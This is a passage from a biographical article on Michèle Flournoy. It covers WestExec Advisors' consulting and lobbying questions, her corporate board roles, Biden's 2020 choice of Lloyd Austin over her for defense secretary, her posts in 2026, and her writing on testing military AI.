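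On its website, WestExec Advisors offers to test a client's strategy by arguing against it, or to run exercises in which executives rehearse decisions in a simulated crisis. It also studies planned investments and maps the officials and other people who matter to a client's plans. One employee described the service to Guyer as an "on-call National Security Council". The founders offered to help start-ups through the Pentagon's contracting bureaucracy, and advised large defense contractors on explaining new technology to visitors from Congress. Most clients could speak to Flournoy or Blinken directly.

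### Where advice ends and lobbying begins

Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, a person is a client's lobbyist only if they are paid to contact officials more than once on the client's behalf and spend at least 20 percent of their time for that client on lobbying over three months. Preparing for these contacts counts toward the 20 percent, but a consultant who never makes them doesn't have to register. Registered lobbying firms must disclose their clients and the agencies they contact, but strategic advisory firms don't have to. Ethics experts speak of "shadow lobbying" when clients use such firms' advice to influence policy, according to Kim and Bruggeman's ABC News report *Watchdogs concerned about some Biden appointees' opaque consulting work* (2021).

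The WestExec employee told Guyer that the firm would tell clients whom to talk to, but would not meet officials for them or arrange introductions. Advisers who follow this rule are not lobbying in the legal sense, but the client may still arrive at the right office with an argument that a former official helped to prepare. A former Obama official told Guyer that the test should be whether people made a living by "monetizing a set of relationships", rather than whether they were registered as lobbyists.

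WestExec's partnership with Jigsaw, Google's in-house think tank, does not seem to have involved lobbying, and nobody has reported that WestExec approached officials for Google. The firm launched as Jigsaw's official "strategic partner". Jigsaw said the two shared information about technology and global security, and Flournoy said the partnership was meant to bring together national security and cybersecurity specialists. It gave Google a close relationship with the firm without making it a client. "We do not have Google as a client — yet," Flournoy told The Intercept. WestExec later dropped Jigsaw from its list of partners, but Guyer found that she and Blinken continued to discuss possible geopolitical threats informally with Google engineers and executives. He also reported that Schmidt Futures, the philanthropy of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, had hired WestExec.

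Windward, a paying client of WestExec, uses artificial intelligence to track ships. Two former Israeli naval intelligence officers founded the company in 2010. Guyer confirmed that WestExec worked for Windward but did not establish what the work was, so it is unclear how close it came to lobbying.

The hardest case involves arms sales to Saudi Arabia, which was then fighting in Yemen. On January 7, 2019, Flournoy and Blinken chaired a meeting of Foreign Policy for America, a liberal organization. The invitation did not mention WestExec. More than 50 representatives of national security groups attended, and most wanted to end all weapons sales to the Saudis. According to two of them, Flournoy argued for putting conditions on the sales instead, and said that defense contractors wouldn't lobby against the conditions. She told Guyer that she had distinguished between offensive and defensive weapons,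 and that Saudi Arabia needed advanced Patriot missiles to protect itself. Raytheon makes Patriots and had also sold the Saudis more than $3 billion worth of bombs, and two people in the room thought Flournoy sounded as if she were working for the company.

She replied that Raytheon "was not being considered as a client at that point", but would not confirm whether it had become one by 2020. Another WestExec employee would say only that Raytheon was "in the ballpark" and that the firm worked for one of the five largest defense contractors. That contractor may have been Boeing, another of the five, which later appeared on Blinken's list of clients. Robert Work, who had joined WestExec as an adviser, sat on Raytheon's board.

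Flournoy was speaking to advocates, not officials, so she was not lobbying in the legal sense. The evidence does not show that a client paid for her position, and there was a military argument for it, because Yemen's Houthi rebels had been firing missiles at Saudi cities. Those at the meeting rejected her advice. But she was arguing about arms sales while running a firm that took defense clients, and people relying only on the invitation would not have known that.

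### What the disclosures show

Blinken had to file a financial disclosure when Biden nominated him as secretary of state, and he got permission from his former clients to name them. They included Boeing, Microsoft, Facebook, AT&T, FedEx, the investment firm Blackstone and the Japanese conglomerate SoftBank. He had earned more than $1 million from WestExec in two years.

The list confirms that WestExec worked for large technology, defense and financial companies, as its founders had said in general terms. It does not show which of these clients Flournoy advised. She did not join the administration, and no comparable list of her own clients is public.

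Other disclosures show that Avril Haines, a former deputy director of the CIA, had advised clients on subjects including how the Pentagon tests machine-learning systems. Her clients included Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization. She told senators that she had worked for WestExec less than a day a month on average.

### The revolving-door criticism

The revolving door is the movement of people between government posts and companies that deal with government. William Hartung, an arms control expert at the Center for International Policy, told The Intercept that it can distort policy because former officials use their expertise and contacts to push for decisions that benefit them financially. Critics apply this argument to WestExec.

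Critics object first to the firm's secrecy about its clients. If the public doesn't know who pays a former official, it can't judge whether her policy advice also serves a client. Guyer asked WestExec and the Biden campaign for the client list several times, and neither provided it. Flournoy said the firm was careful about defense work: "There's work we would do, and there's work we wouldn't do." That may well be true, but outsiders can't check it without the list.

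Critics also object to the firm's use of recent officials. Flournoy doesn't deny using them, since she advertised their current knowledge and contacts. She defends the work as useful to the government, which needs technology that traditional contractors don't make. "Building bridges between Silicon Valley and the U.S. government is really, really important," she told Guyer.

Project Maven, a Pentagon program that uses AI to identify objects and people in drone video, became the best-known example. Work had launched it as deputy secretary. In 2018, Google employees protested their company's part in it, and Google decided not to renew its contract. Work, by then at WestExec, publicly criticized the protesters. The Intercept wrote that WestExec's officials were "deeply involved with the project", but its evidence concerns Work's time in government and his later comments. Flournoy said, "WestExec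 has done no work on Project Maven. Period." No published evidence contradicts her. Work's move from the Pentagon to a firm that helps technology companies sell to it is still a clear example of the revolving door.

WestExec's advisers expected to return to power, so a company might hire them partly for the goodwill of future officials, and advisers might avoid taking positions that would upset future clients. Chadda said he had wanted a firm for people "enthusiastic about serving again". Another member told Guyer that if Biden won, companies would come to WestExec to find out what the commerce secretary was thinking, because someone at the firm would probably know the secretary or an aide. Flournoy said that the policy views she expressed were "solely my own, no one else's".

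The facts behind the criticism are largely undisputed, and people at WestExec supplied several of them. But the critics have no documented case in which a client's money changed a position that Flournoy took. While the client list stays confidential, neither they nor Flournoy can prove whether this happened.

### Board and adviser roles to 2020

Flournoy's outside roles gave her other interests in defense spending. Booz Allen Hamilton's *Booz Allen Appoints Michèle Flournoy and Ellen Jewett to Board of Directors* (2018) announced that she would become a director that October. The consulting firm, which had about 24,600 employees at the time, gets much of its business from the federal government. Guyer counted 61 contracts that it signed with the Defense Department between her appointment and the summer of 2020. That number is unremarkable for a contractor of its size, and Guyer doesn't claim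 that she helped to win the contracts.

Two figures have been reported for her pay from Booz Allen. Guyer reported $192,474, of which $76,986 was cash. The company's proxy statement lists $250,035 for the fiscal year that ended in March 2020, with $100,000 in cash and the rest in stock. Both are probably right. Directors received a standard $100,000 a year in cash, and $76,986 is exactly that amount prorated for the 281 days from her appointment to the end of July 2019, when the board's pay year ended. The higher figure was the usual pay for a full year, and most other directors received about the same.

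She and Blinken also joined Pine Island Capital Partners, a private equity firm led by John Thain, the last chief executive of Merrill Lynch. Its other recruits included retired senators, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs and Lloyd Austin. Private equity firms buy companies, try to make them more valuable and sell them, so their partners can profit more directly than a consultant on a fixed fee if a company they own wins government contracts. Common Dreams (2020), quoting The New York Times, reported that WestExec and Pine Island called themselves strategic partners and shared some of the same people.

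In November 2020 Pine Island launched a blank-check company, which raises money from investors before looking for a business to buy. Paul Hastings' *Pine Island Acquisition Corp. Prices IPO* (2020), a law firm's announcement, put the offering at $200 million and said the company would focus on aerospace, defense and government services. The company never completed a purchase, and SPAC Research's *Pine Island Acquisition Corp* lists it as liquidated in October 2022. Guyer does not say how much Flournoy earned from Pine Island.

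By 2020 she was also a senior adviser to SparkCognition Government Systems, a new subsidiary that supplied the AI company SparkCognition's software to government agencies. She sat on the board of Amida Technology Solutions as well. Guyer does not report her pay for either role. Her work for SparkCognition is the clearest example of her personal stake in the military's use of commercial AI, a subject she often discussed in public.

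### WestExec since 2020

Biden passed over Flournoy for defense secretary, but many of her colleagues took jobs under him. In mid-2021 The Intercept counted more than 15 WestExec consultants who had joined the administration in less than six months. Blinken was secretary of state, Haines was director of national intelligence, Jen Psaki was White House press secretary and Lisa Monaco was deputy attorney general. Some had only slight ties to the firm. Ely Ratner, for example, who went to the Pentagon to work on China, had earned $11,450 from WestExec and more than $400,000 from CNAS.

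Kathleen Clark, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis, argued that decades-old ethics laws were inadequate for a situation in which a single firm supplied so many senior officials. She warned that "the private sector can in essence co-opt the public sector." A White House spokesperson replied that private experience was part of the broad skills these officials brought to government.

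Biden's ethics rules barred appointees for two years from matters involving their former clients. Blinken also agreed to stay out of matters that could involve WestExec's work until he had been paid in full for his stake, unless he got specific approval. The public could check compliance only if it knew who the clients were, but Kim and Bruggeman found that officials did not have to name clients who had paid them less than $5,000 or whose contracts required secrecy. David Cohen, a WestExec adviser who became deputy director of the CIA, didn't have to publish a disclosure because the law exempts spy agency officials.

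Some who left WestExec for government have since returned. WestExec Advisors' *Our Team* lists Celeste Wallander, who became an assistant secretary of defense under Biden, and John Costello, who served in the White House cyber office. It also lists Vikram Singh, a senior vice president who followed Flournoy from CNAS to the Pentagon in 2009.

The founders sold control of the firm. In 2021 Teneo, a consultancy with more than 850 employees that advises chief executives, became "a significant minority shareholder", and the next year it bought a majority stake. WestExec, which had grown to more than 40 people by then, kept its name and its three managing partners, Flournoy, Aguirre and Chadda. Neither deal's announcement gave a price. Flournoy said the second investment would speed up growth and allow the firm to offer more services.

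Trump's return to office tested how much WestExec's business depended on having allies in government. Politico's *Dem-leaning WestExec Advisors lost big-name clients since the election* (2025) reported in March that four clients had ended their contracts since November: the software company Palantir, SoftBank, the chipmaker GlobalFoundries and the electronics maker Samsung. Six people familiar with the matter said each had been a client for at least a few years. Palantir and SoftBank had recently hired a lobbying firm run by Jeff Miller, a leading Trump fundraiser.

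A WestExec spokesperson answered that 2024 had been a record year, that several new clients had signed since January, and that "good business advice isn't partisan." People familiar with the departures said that SoftBank wanted consultants closer to the new administration, Samsung and GlobalFoundries had changed their priorities, and Palantir and WestExec had parted by mutual agreement. SoftBank's departure supports the critics' view that some clients were paying for access to Democrats as well as for analysis. The health of the whole firm is hard to judge from four departures because its total number of clients is secret.

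WestExec has always called itself bipartisan, and it has added prominent Republicans. When Mac Thornberry, a former Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, joined, the firm advertised a growing "congressional strategy offering". In June 2026 it hired Emma Doyle, a former White House deputy chief of staff, and Will Turner, a former Commerce Department official who had worked for a Republican congressman. In its announcement, the firm listed "government affairs" among its subjects and said Turner would support the design of "government-wide campaigns". This is closer to lobbying than the geopolitical risk advice the firm advertised at its launch, although its advisers can help plan a campaign without registering as lobbyists if they leave contact with officials to others.

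## Consideration for Secretary of Defense and present roles

People had discussed Flournoy as a possible Secretary of Defense well before 2020. When Chuck Hagel resigned from the post in November 2014, Easton (2014) wrote in the Fortune profile *Michèle Flournoy* that people in Washington named her whenever they speculated about who might be the first woman to hold it. The next day Flournoy told the CNAS board that she had asked Obama not to consider her, and he chose Ash Carter.

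In 2016, many expected Hillary Clinton to appoint Flournoy secretary of defense if Clinton became president. After Donald Trump won, Flournoy withdrew from vetting for the job of deputy to James Mattis, a retired Marine general.

### The 2020 selection

On November 15, 2020, twelve days after the election, the Associated Press described Flournoy as Biden's likely choice for Secretary of Defense in an article that Fortune carried. Officials speaking anonymously said she had been an early front-runner, and few other names were circulating.

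Doubts about Flournoy's nomination became public on November 23, when Biden named most of his national security team but no defense secretary. Six people close to the transition told Politico that he was "not entirely sold" on her, according to Political Wire's *Biden's Pick for Defense Secretary Still in Flux* (2020). Fox News's sources said he planned to nominate her. Four days later, Axios' *Scoop* (2020) reported that Biden was also considering Lloyd Austin, a retired Army general who had commanded US forces in the Middle East. The others on the shortlist were Jeh Johnson, a former secretary of homeland security, and Senator Tammy Duckworth, an Iraq War veteran.

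Biden offered Austin the job over the weekend of December 5, according to a source quoted in *House chairman endorses Flournoy to be Biden's Secretary of Defense nominee*, a CNN report on KVIA. Adam Smith, the Democratic chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, seems not to have known about the offer when he told reporters on Monday that Flournoy was "hands down the best qualified person for the job". News of Austin's selection broke a few hours later.

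Biden confirmed on December 8 that he had chosen retired Gen. Lloyd Austin as his nominee for secretary of defense. Flournoy called Austin "a man of deep integrity" and a friend, and offered to help him succeed, according to The Hill's *Biden officially taps retired Gen. Lloyd Austin as Pentagon nominee*.

### The case for Flournoy

Smith argued that Flournoy had the experience to understand the Pentagon's bureaucracy, which he thought a secretary needed to make changes last. Arnold Punaro, a retired Marine general and former staff director of the Senate Armed Services Committee, called her "incredibly well-qualified". The Associated Press expected her moderate views to win votes from both parties.

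Her supporters also wanted a woman to run the Pentagon for the first time. But Joyner (2020) pointed out in *Biden Has Many Good Choices at SecDef* that other candidates would also be firsts. Austin or Johnson would be the first Black secretary, and Duckworth would be both the first woman and the first Asian American. Joyner added that although Johnson lacked Flournoy's credentials in defense policy, he had already led a large department, which made him more typical of past secretaries.

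Flournoy's ideas about China gave her supporters a more specific argument for choosing her. In *How to Prevent a War in Asia*, a June 2020 essay in Foreign Affairs, she warned that Chinese leaders might start a war because they underestimated American strength or resolve. She wanted the Pentagon to invest in weapons that would make an attack look hopeless. Her best-known example was a credible threat to sink every Chinese warship, submarine and merchant ship in the South China Sea within 72 hours. Such a threat might deter Beijing from invading or blockading Taiwan.

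Andrew Bacevich, a historian and retired Army colonel, wrote a rebuttal titled *The China Conundrum: Deterrence as Dominance*. The title describes the main difficulty, which is that a force able to destroy a rival's whole fleet in three days might deter an invasion, but the rival could also see it as a threat and build more weapons or plan to strike first. Just Foreign Policy's *Biden Right to Choose Restraint-Minded Defense Secretary Over Longtime War Proponent* (2020) objected to the cost of her approach and the risk of a catastrophic war.

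In *The Real Reason Biden's Pick for Pentagon Chief is the Wrong Choice*, Mastro opposed Austin's selection partly because of China. She worried that Biden was putting a safe choice ahead of preparing for competition with Beijing and advancing women at the Pentagon.

### The case against her

The opposition came mainly from the left. On November 30, five groups, including CodePink and Our Revolution, asked Biden to pick someone without ties to the weapons industry or a history of favoring war. Common Dreams (2020) reported that they cited Flournoy's support for the Afghan surge and the intervention in Libya.

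Yemeni American organizations helped organize a second appeal, which at least seven groups signed. Peoples and Burns (2020) reported in *Biden facing growing pressure over secretary of defense pick* that the signatories included Justice Democrats and Demand Progress. The groups objected to Flournoy's record on Saudi Arabia, Yemen and Afghanistan and to her "opaque history of private-sector activity". They suggested Duckworth or Senator Kirsten Gillibrand instead, though Gillibrand seemed to have little interest in the job.

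The letter's strongest point concerned Biden, who had been the most senior official to oppose the troop surge in Afghanistan, while Flournoy had argued for the counterinsurgency strategy behind it. Its claim about drones is weaker. Just Foreign Policy's *Yemeni led Letter to Biden regarding Flournoy Concerns* (2020) argued that advice from CNAS to the United Arab Emirates, and the think tank's criticism of strict export limits, had "laid groundwork" for Trump's plan to sell the country 18 drones for nearly $3 billion. But Trump had his own reasons to approve the sale, which came soon after the Emirates recognized Israel.

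Some critics asked whether her support for the surge and for continued arms sales to Saudi Arabia suited the interests of Booz Allen Hamilton. The surge is a poor example, because Obama ordered it in 2009 and she joined the board in 2018. The arms sales are a fairer example, because she argued for continuing them while holding corporate posts. A spokesperson told CNN that Flournoy's business experience did not influence her policy views and that as a director she had no part in winning contracts.

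Breaking Defense's *Key Democrats Lukewarm on SecDef Nominee* (2020) reported that some groups also opposed her for supporting the Iraq War while at the Pentagon. That is misleading, because she was at a think tank when the war began in 2003, and the United States was preparing to withdraw by the time she returned to the Pentagon in 2009.

### Why Biden chose Austin

Biden explained his choice of Lloyd Austin in a statement and in an essay for The Atlantic. He wrote that he and Austin wanted diplomats to lead foreign policy and force to be used only as a last resort, as Marine Corps Times' *Biden* (2020) reported. He praised Austin's part in bringing 150,000 troops home from Iraq, and expected the next secretary to manage the logistics of distributing COVID-19 vaccines, according to The Week's *Biden cites Gen. Austin's experience pulling troops out of Iraq*. He also thought it was time for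 the Pentagon's leaders to reflect the diversity of the troops. "Above all", he wrote, "I know how he reacts under pressure" (quoted in Overt Defense's *Biden Picks Lloyd Austin as Secretary of Defense Nominee*, 2020).

These are the documented reasons. They explain what Biden liked about Austin, but not what, if anything, he held against Flournoy.

Only anonymous reporting explains why Biden chose Austin over Flournoy. Axios's sources named race, experience and Biden's "comfort level" as factors, and said he lacked the long relationship with Flournoy that he had with Antony Blinken. Two Obama White House officials who remained close to Biden made a similar point to Politico. The account is plausible because public evidence supports parts of it. Biden wrote of the many hours he had spent with Austin in the Situation Room and with troops abroad, and he had attended Austin's change-of-command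 ceremony in Iraq in 2010.

Biden also faced public pressure to choose a Black nominee. James Clyburn, a South Carolina congressman and one of Biden's most important allies, complained that the early appointments included too few African Americans. Given Biden's own remark about diversity, race likely counted in Austin's favor, though nobody outside Biden's circle can say how much.

Activists gave themselves more credit. In Common Dreams (2020), Norman Solomon wrote that activism had turned "Defense Secretary Flournoy" from a certainty into "a lost fantasy". CNN noted that Biden's delay gave her critics time to organize, but Air Force Times' *No SecDef pick from Biden as Flournoy hits resistance from progressives* (2020) found it unclear how much their resistance mattered. Doubts about her had also reached the press a week before the five groups issued their statement.

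Just Foreign Policy saw the choice of Austin as a victory for military restraint. Austin had carried out the withdrawal from Iraq on Obama's schedule, although Burns, Balsamo and colleagues (2020) reported in *AP sources* that he had disagreed with Obama's decision to leave completely in 2011. His willingness to carry out a policy he disagreed with may have appealed to Biden, who had watched generals press Obama for more troops in Afghanistan.

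### Comparing their ties to industry

Flournoy's ties to defense companies probably do not explain why Biden rejected her, since Austin, whom he chose instead, had no fewer. Austin's *Public Financial Disclosure Report* (2021) lists positions at two firms where Flournoy also held positions, and a seat on the board of one of the largest weapons makers in the world.

| | Flournoy in 2020 | Austin in 2020 |
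|---|---|---|
| Booz Allen Hamilton | Director since October 2018, paid about $250,000 a year in cash and stock | Member of an advisory board since November 2018, with $200,000 in fees reported |
| Pine Island Capital Partners | Member of its team | Member of its team since September |
| Large weapons makers | No board seat; WestExec had at least one as a client | Director of Raytheon Technologies and its predecessor since 2016 |
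| Own consulting firm | WestExec Advisors, with more than a dozen consultants | Austin Strategy Group, which he owned alone |

According to Inside Defense's yearly figures, Raytheon and its predecessor, United Technologies, paid Austin about $1.4 million from 2016 to 2019. He also reported Raytheon stock units worth between $565,000 and $1.15 million, and promised to sell his stake in the company within 90 days of confirmation. *SD Austin Screening Arrangement* (Austin, 2021) required his staff to send matters involving Raytheon to his deputy for four years, and those involving Booz Allen or Pine Island for two.

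Just Foreign Policy conceded that Austin had "problematic ties to the defense industry" and declined to endorse him fully. Johnson, the other finalist, sat on the board of Lockheed Martin.

Industry ties may have made Flournoy's nomination harder to defend, but they can't explain why Biden preferred Austin, even if the specific concern was WestExec's secret client list. Austin could name the companies that paid him, whereas Flournoy would have needed her clients' permission to name them. But Biden had already chosen two of her WestExec colleagues, Blinken and Avril Haines, for other senior posts.

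### The seven-year rule

Choosing Austin created a legal problem for Biden that choosing Flournoy would not have. When Congress created the post of defense secretary in 1947, it barred anyone who had been an active-duty officer in the previous ten years, in order to keep the armed forces under civilian control. It shortened the period to seven years in 2008. A recently retired general may favor his old service, or rely on former comrades and miss the advice of civilians.

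To waive the rule, both houses of Congress must pass a law, whereas an ordinary nominee needs only Senate confirmation. Austin needed a waiver because he had retired from the military in 2016, but Flournoy did not because she had never served.

Before Austin, Congress had granted two waivers, to George Marshall in 1950 and to Mattis in January 2017. The Senate approved the Mattis waiver by 81 to 17 and the House by 268 to 151, with only 36 Democrats in favor in the House. Some lawmakers warned that they would be reluctant to grant another. Critics later complained that Mattis had surrounded himself with military officers and given too little weight to civilian views.

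Democratic senators Richard Blumenthal and Jon Tester, who had opposed the Mattis waiver, came out against one for Austin on the day Biden announced his choice. Blumenthal said a waiver would violate the principle of civilian control over a nonpolitical military. Elissa Slotkin, a Democratic congresswoman and former Pentagon official, respected Austin but thought relations between civilians and the military needed rebalancing.

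Smith, who had wanted Flournoy, helped pass the waiver. On January 19, 2021, he urged House Democrats to support it, writing in tweets collected by The American Presidency Project that he was "one hundred percent convinced" of Austin's commitment to civilian control. The House approved the waiver by 326 to 78 and the Senate by 69 to 27. The Senate confirmed Austin on January 22 by 93 to 2. Later that year, Congress lengthened the waiting period to ten years for retired generals and admirals.

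### Posts and boards in 2026

Flournoy remained at WestExec and took on a larger role at CNAS. Its board elected her chair in March 2021, with the media executive James Murdoch as vice chair (Stevens, *Michèle Flournoy Named Chair of CNAS Board of Directors*, 2021). In December 2021 the Pentagon named her to its Defense Policy Board, which advises the secretary, deputy secretary and policy chief (CNAS, *Michèle Flournoy and Richard Fontaine Named to Defense Policy Board*, 2021). Her current biographies list her as a former member but don't give the date she left. Her membership ended no later than April 2025, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed all the members.

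Her main corporate directorship is still at Booz Allen Hamilton, where shareholders reelected her on July 22, 2026, along with the nine other nominees. Booz Allen Hamilton's *Form 8-K* (2026) records 94.3 million votes for her and 3.9 million against. That was 96 percent of the votes cast, but she drew about twice as many votes against as any other nominee. The filing gives no reason, though she chairs the committee that selects directors and oversees how the board is run, and investors with complaints about governance often vote against the chair of that committee.

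Her fellow directors include Robert O'Brien, a national security adviser in Trump's first term, and Mac Thornberry, who also joined WestExec. Booz Allen Hamilton's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Stockholders and Proxy Statement* (2026) also lists her as a member of Microsoft's advisory board.

The best-supported list of her posts in the second half of 2026 is as follows:

| Organization | Role | Latest evidence |
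|---|---|---|
| WestExec Advisors | Managing partner | WestExec biography, September 2026 |
| CNAS | Chair since March 2021 | CNAS biography, May 2026; WestExec biography, September 2026 |
| Booz Allen Hamilton | Director since 2018 | Shareholder vote, July 2026 |
| Amida Technology Solutions, a data company | Director | WestExec biography, September 2026 |
| CARE, an international aid charity | Director | WestExec biography, September 2026 |
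| Council on Foreign Relations | Director | WestExec biography, September 2026 |
| Microsoft | Member of advisory board | Booz Allen proxy statement, June 2026 |
| PIMCO, an investment manager | Member of advisory board | WestExec biography, September 2026 |

Her biographies differ on several other positions. In June 2026, Booz Allen's website still listed her as a director of the rocket company Astra Space and a member of the National Security Agency's advisory board. Booz Allen's proxy statement from the same month says she left Astra in 2024 and is a former member of the advisory board. The proxy statement is more trustworthy because securities law holds Booz Allen responsible for its accuracy.

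GovCon Wire's *Former DoD Official Michele Flournoy Joins Rivada Networks Board* reported her appointment to the board of Rivada, a company planning a satellite network, but WestExec's biography doesn't mention it. The Gates Global Policy Center lists her on its own board. Georgetown University's *The Honorable Michèle Flournoy*, a page from 2024 or earlier, also lists America's Frontier Fund, an investment fund for strategic technologies, and The War Horse, a nonprofit newsroom that covers the military. She may have left some of these boards, or WestExec may have shortened its list.

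### Writing on military AI

Flournoy's interest in AI grew out of her concern about China. In July 2020 she said the United States was losing its military technological advantage and that reversing the trend should be the Pentagon's top priority. AI is a modest part of her published work. Only one of the five recent items CNAS features on her page is about AI.

In October 2020 Flournoy, Haines and their WestExec colleague Gabrielle Chefitz published *Building Trust through Testing*, on how the Pentagon should test systems that use machine learning. The Pentagon traditionally tests a weapon against fixed requirements before buying it in large numbers. That works badly for software that learns from data, which may fail in conditions missing from the data or change whenever its makers retrain it. The paper proposed testing such systems throughout their working lives, with more money for research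 into testing methods and better coordination across the department. It argued that these changes would also speed up adoption, since commanders won't use systems they don't trust.

The argument is sound as engineering. It also suited WestExec, whose clients Haines had advised on this very subject.

In *AI Is Already at War*, published in Foreign Affairs in late 2023, Flournoy argued that AI was already changing how armed forces analyze intelligence, maintain equipment and plan operations, and that the United States had to adopt it faster to stay ahead of China. She also wanted safeguards to keep pace, because an unreliable system could kill civilians or escalate a crisis. She thought the Pentagon needed more technical staff, better testing and steadier funding to adopt AI both quickly and safely.

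But speed and safety can conflict, and a military that fears falling behind will be tempted to cut testing short. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of advocacy groups, has long favored a different remedy, a treaty requiring meaningful human control over the use of force.

Flournoy also joined the board of advisers of the Special Competitive Studies Project. Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt founded the project in 2021 to continue the work of a national AI commission he had chaired. It promotes American leadership in AI and other technologies in competition with China. Robert Work, her former colleague at CNAS and WestExec, joined the same board.
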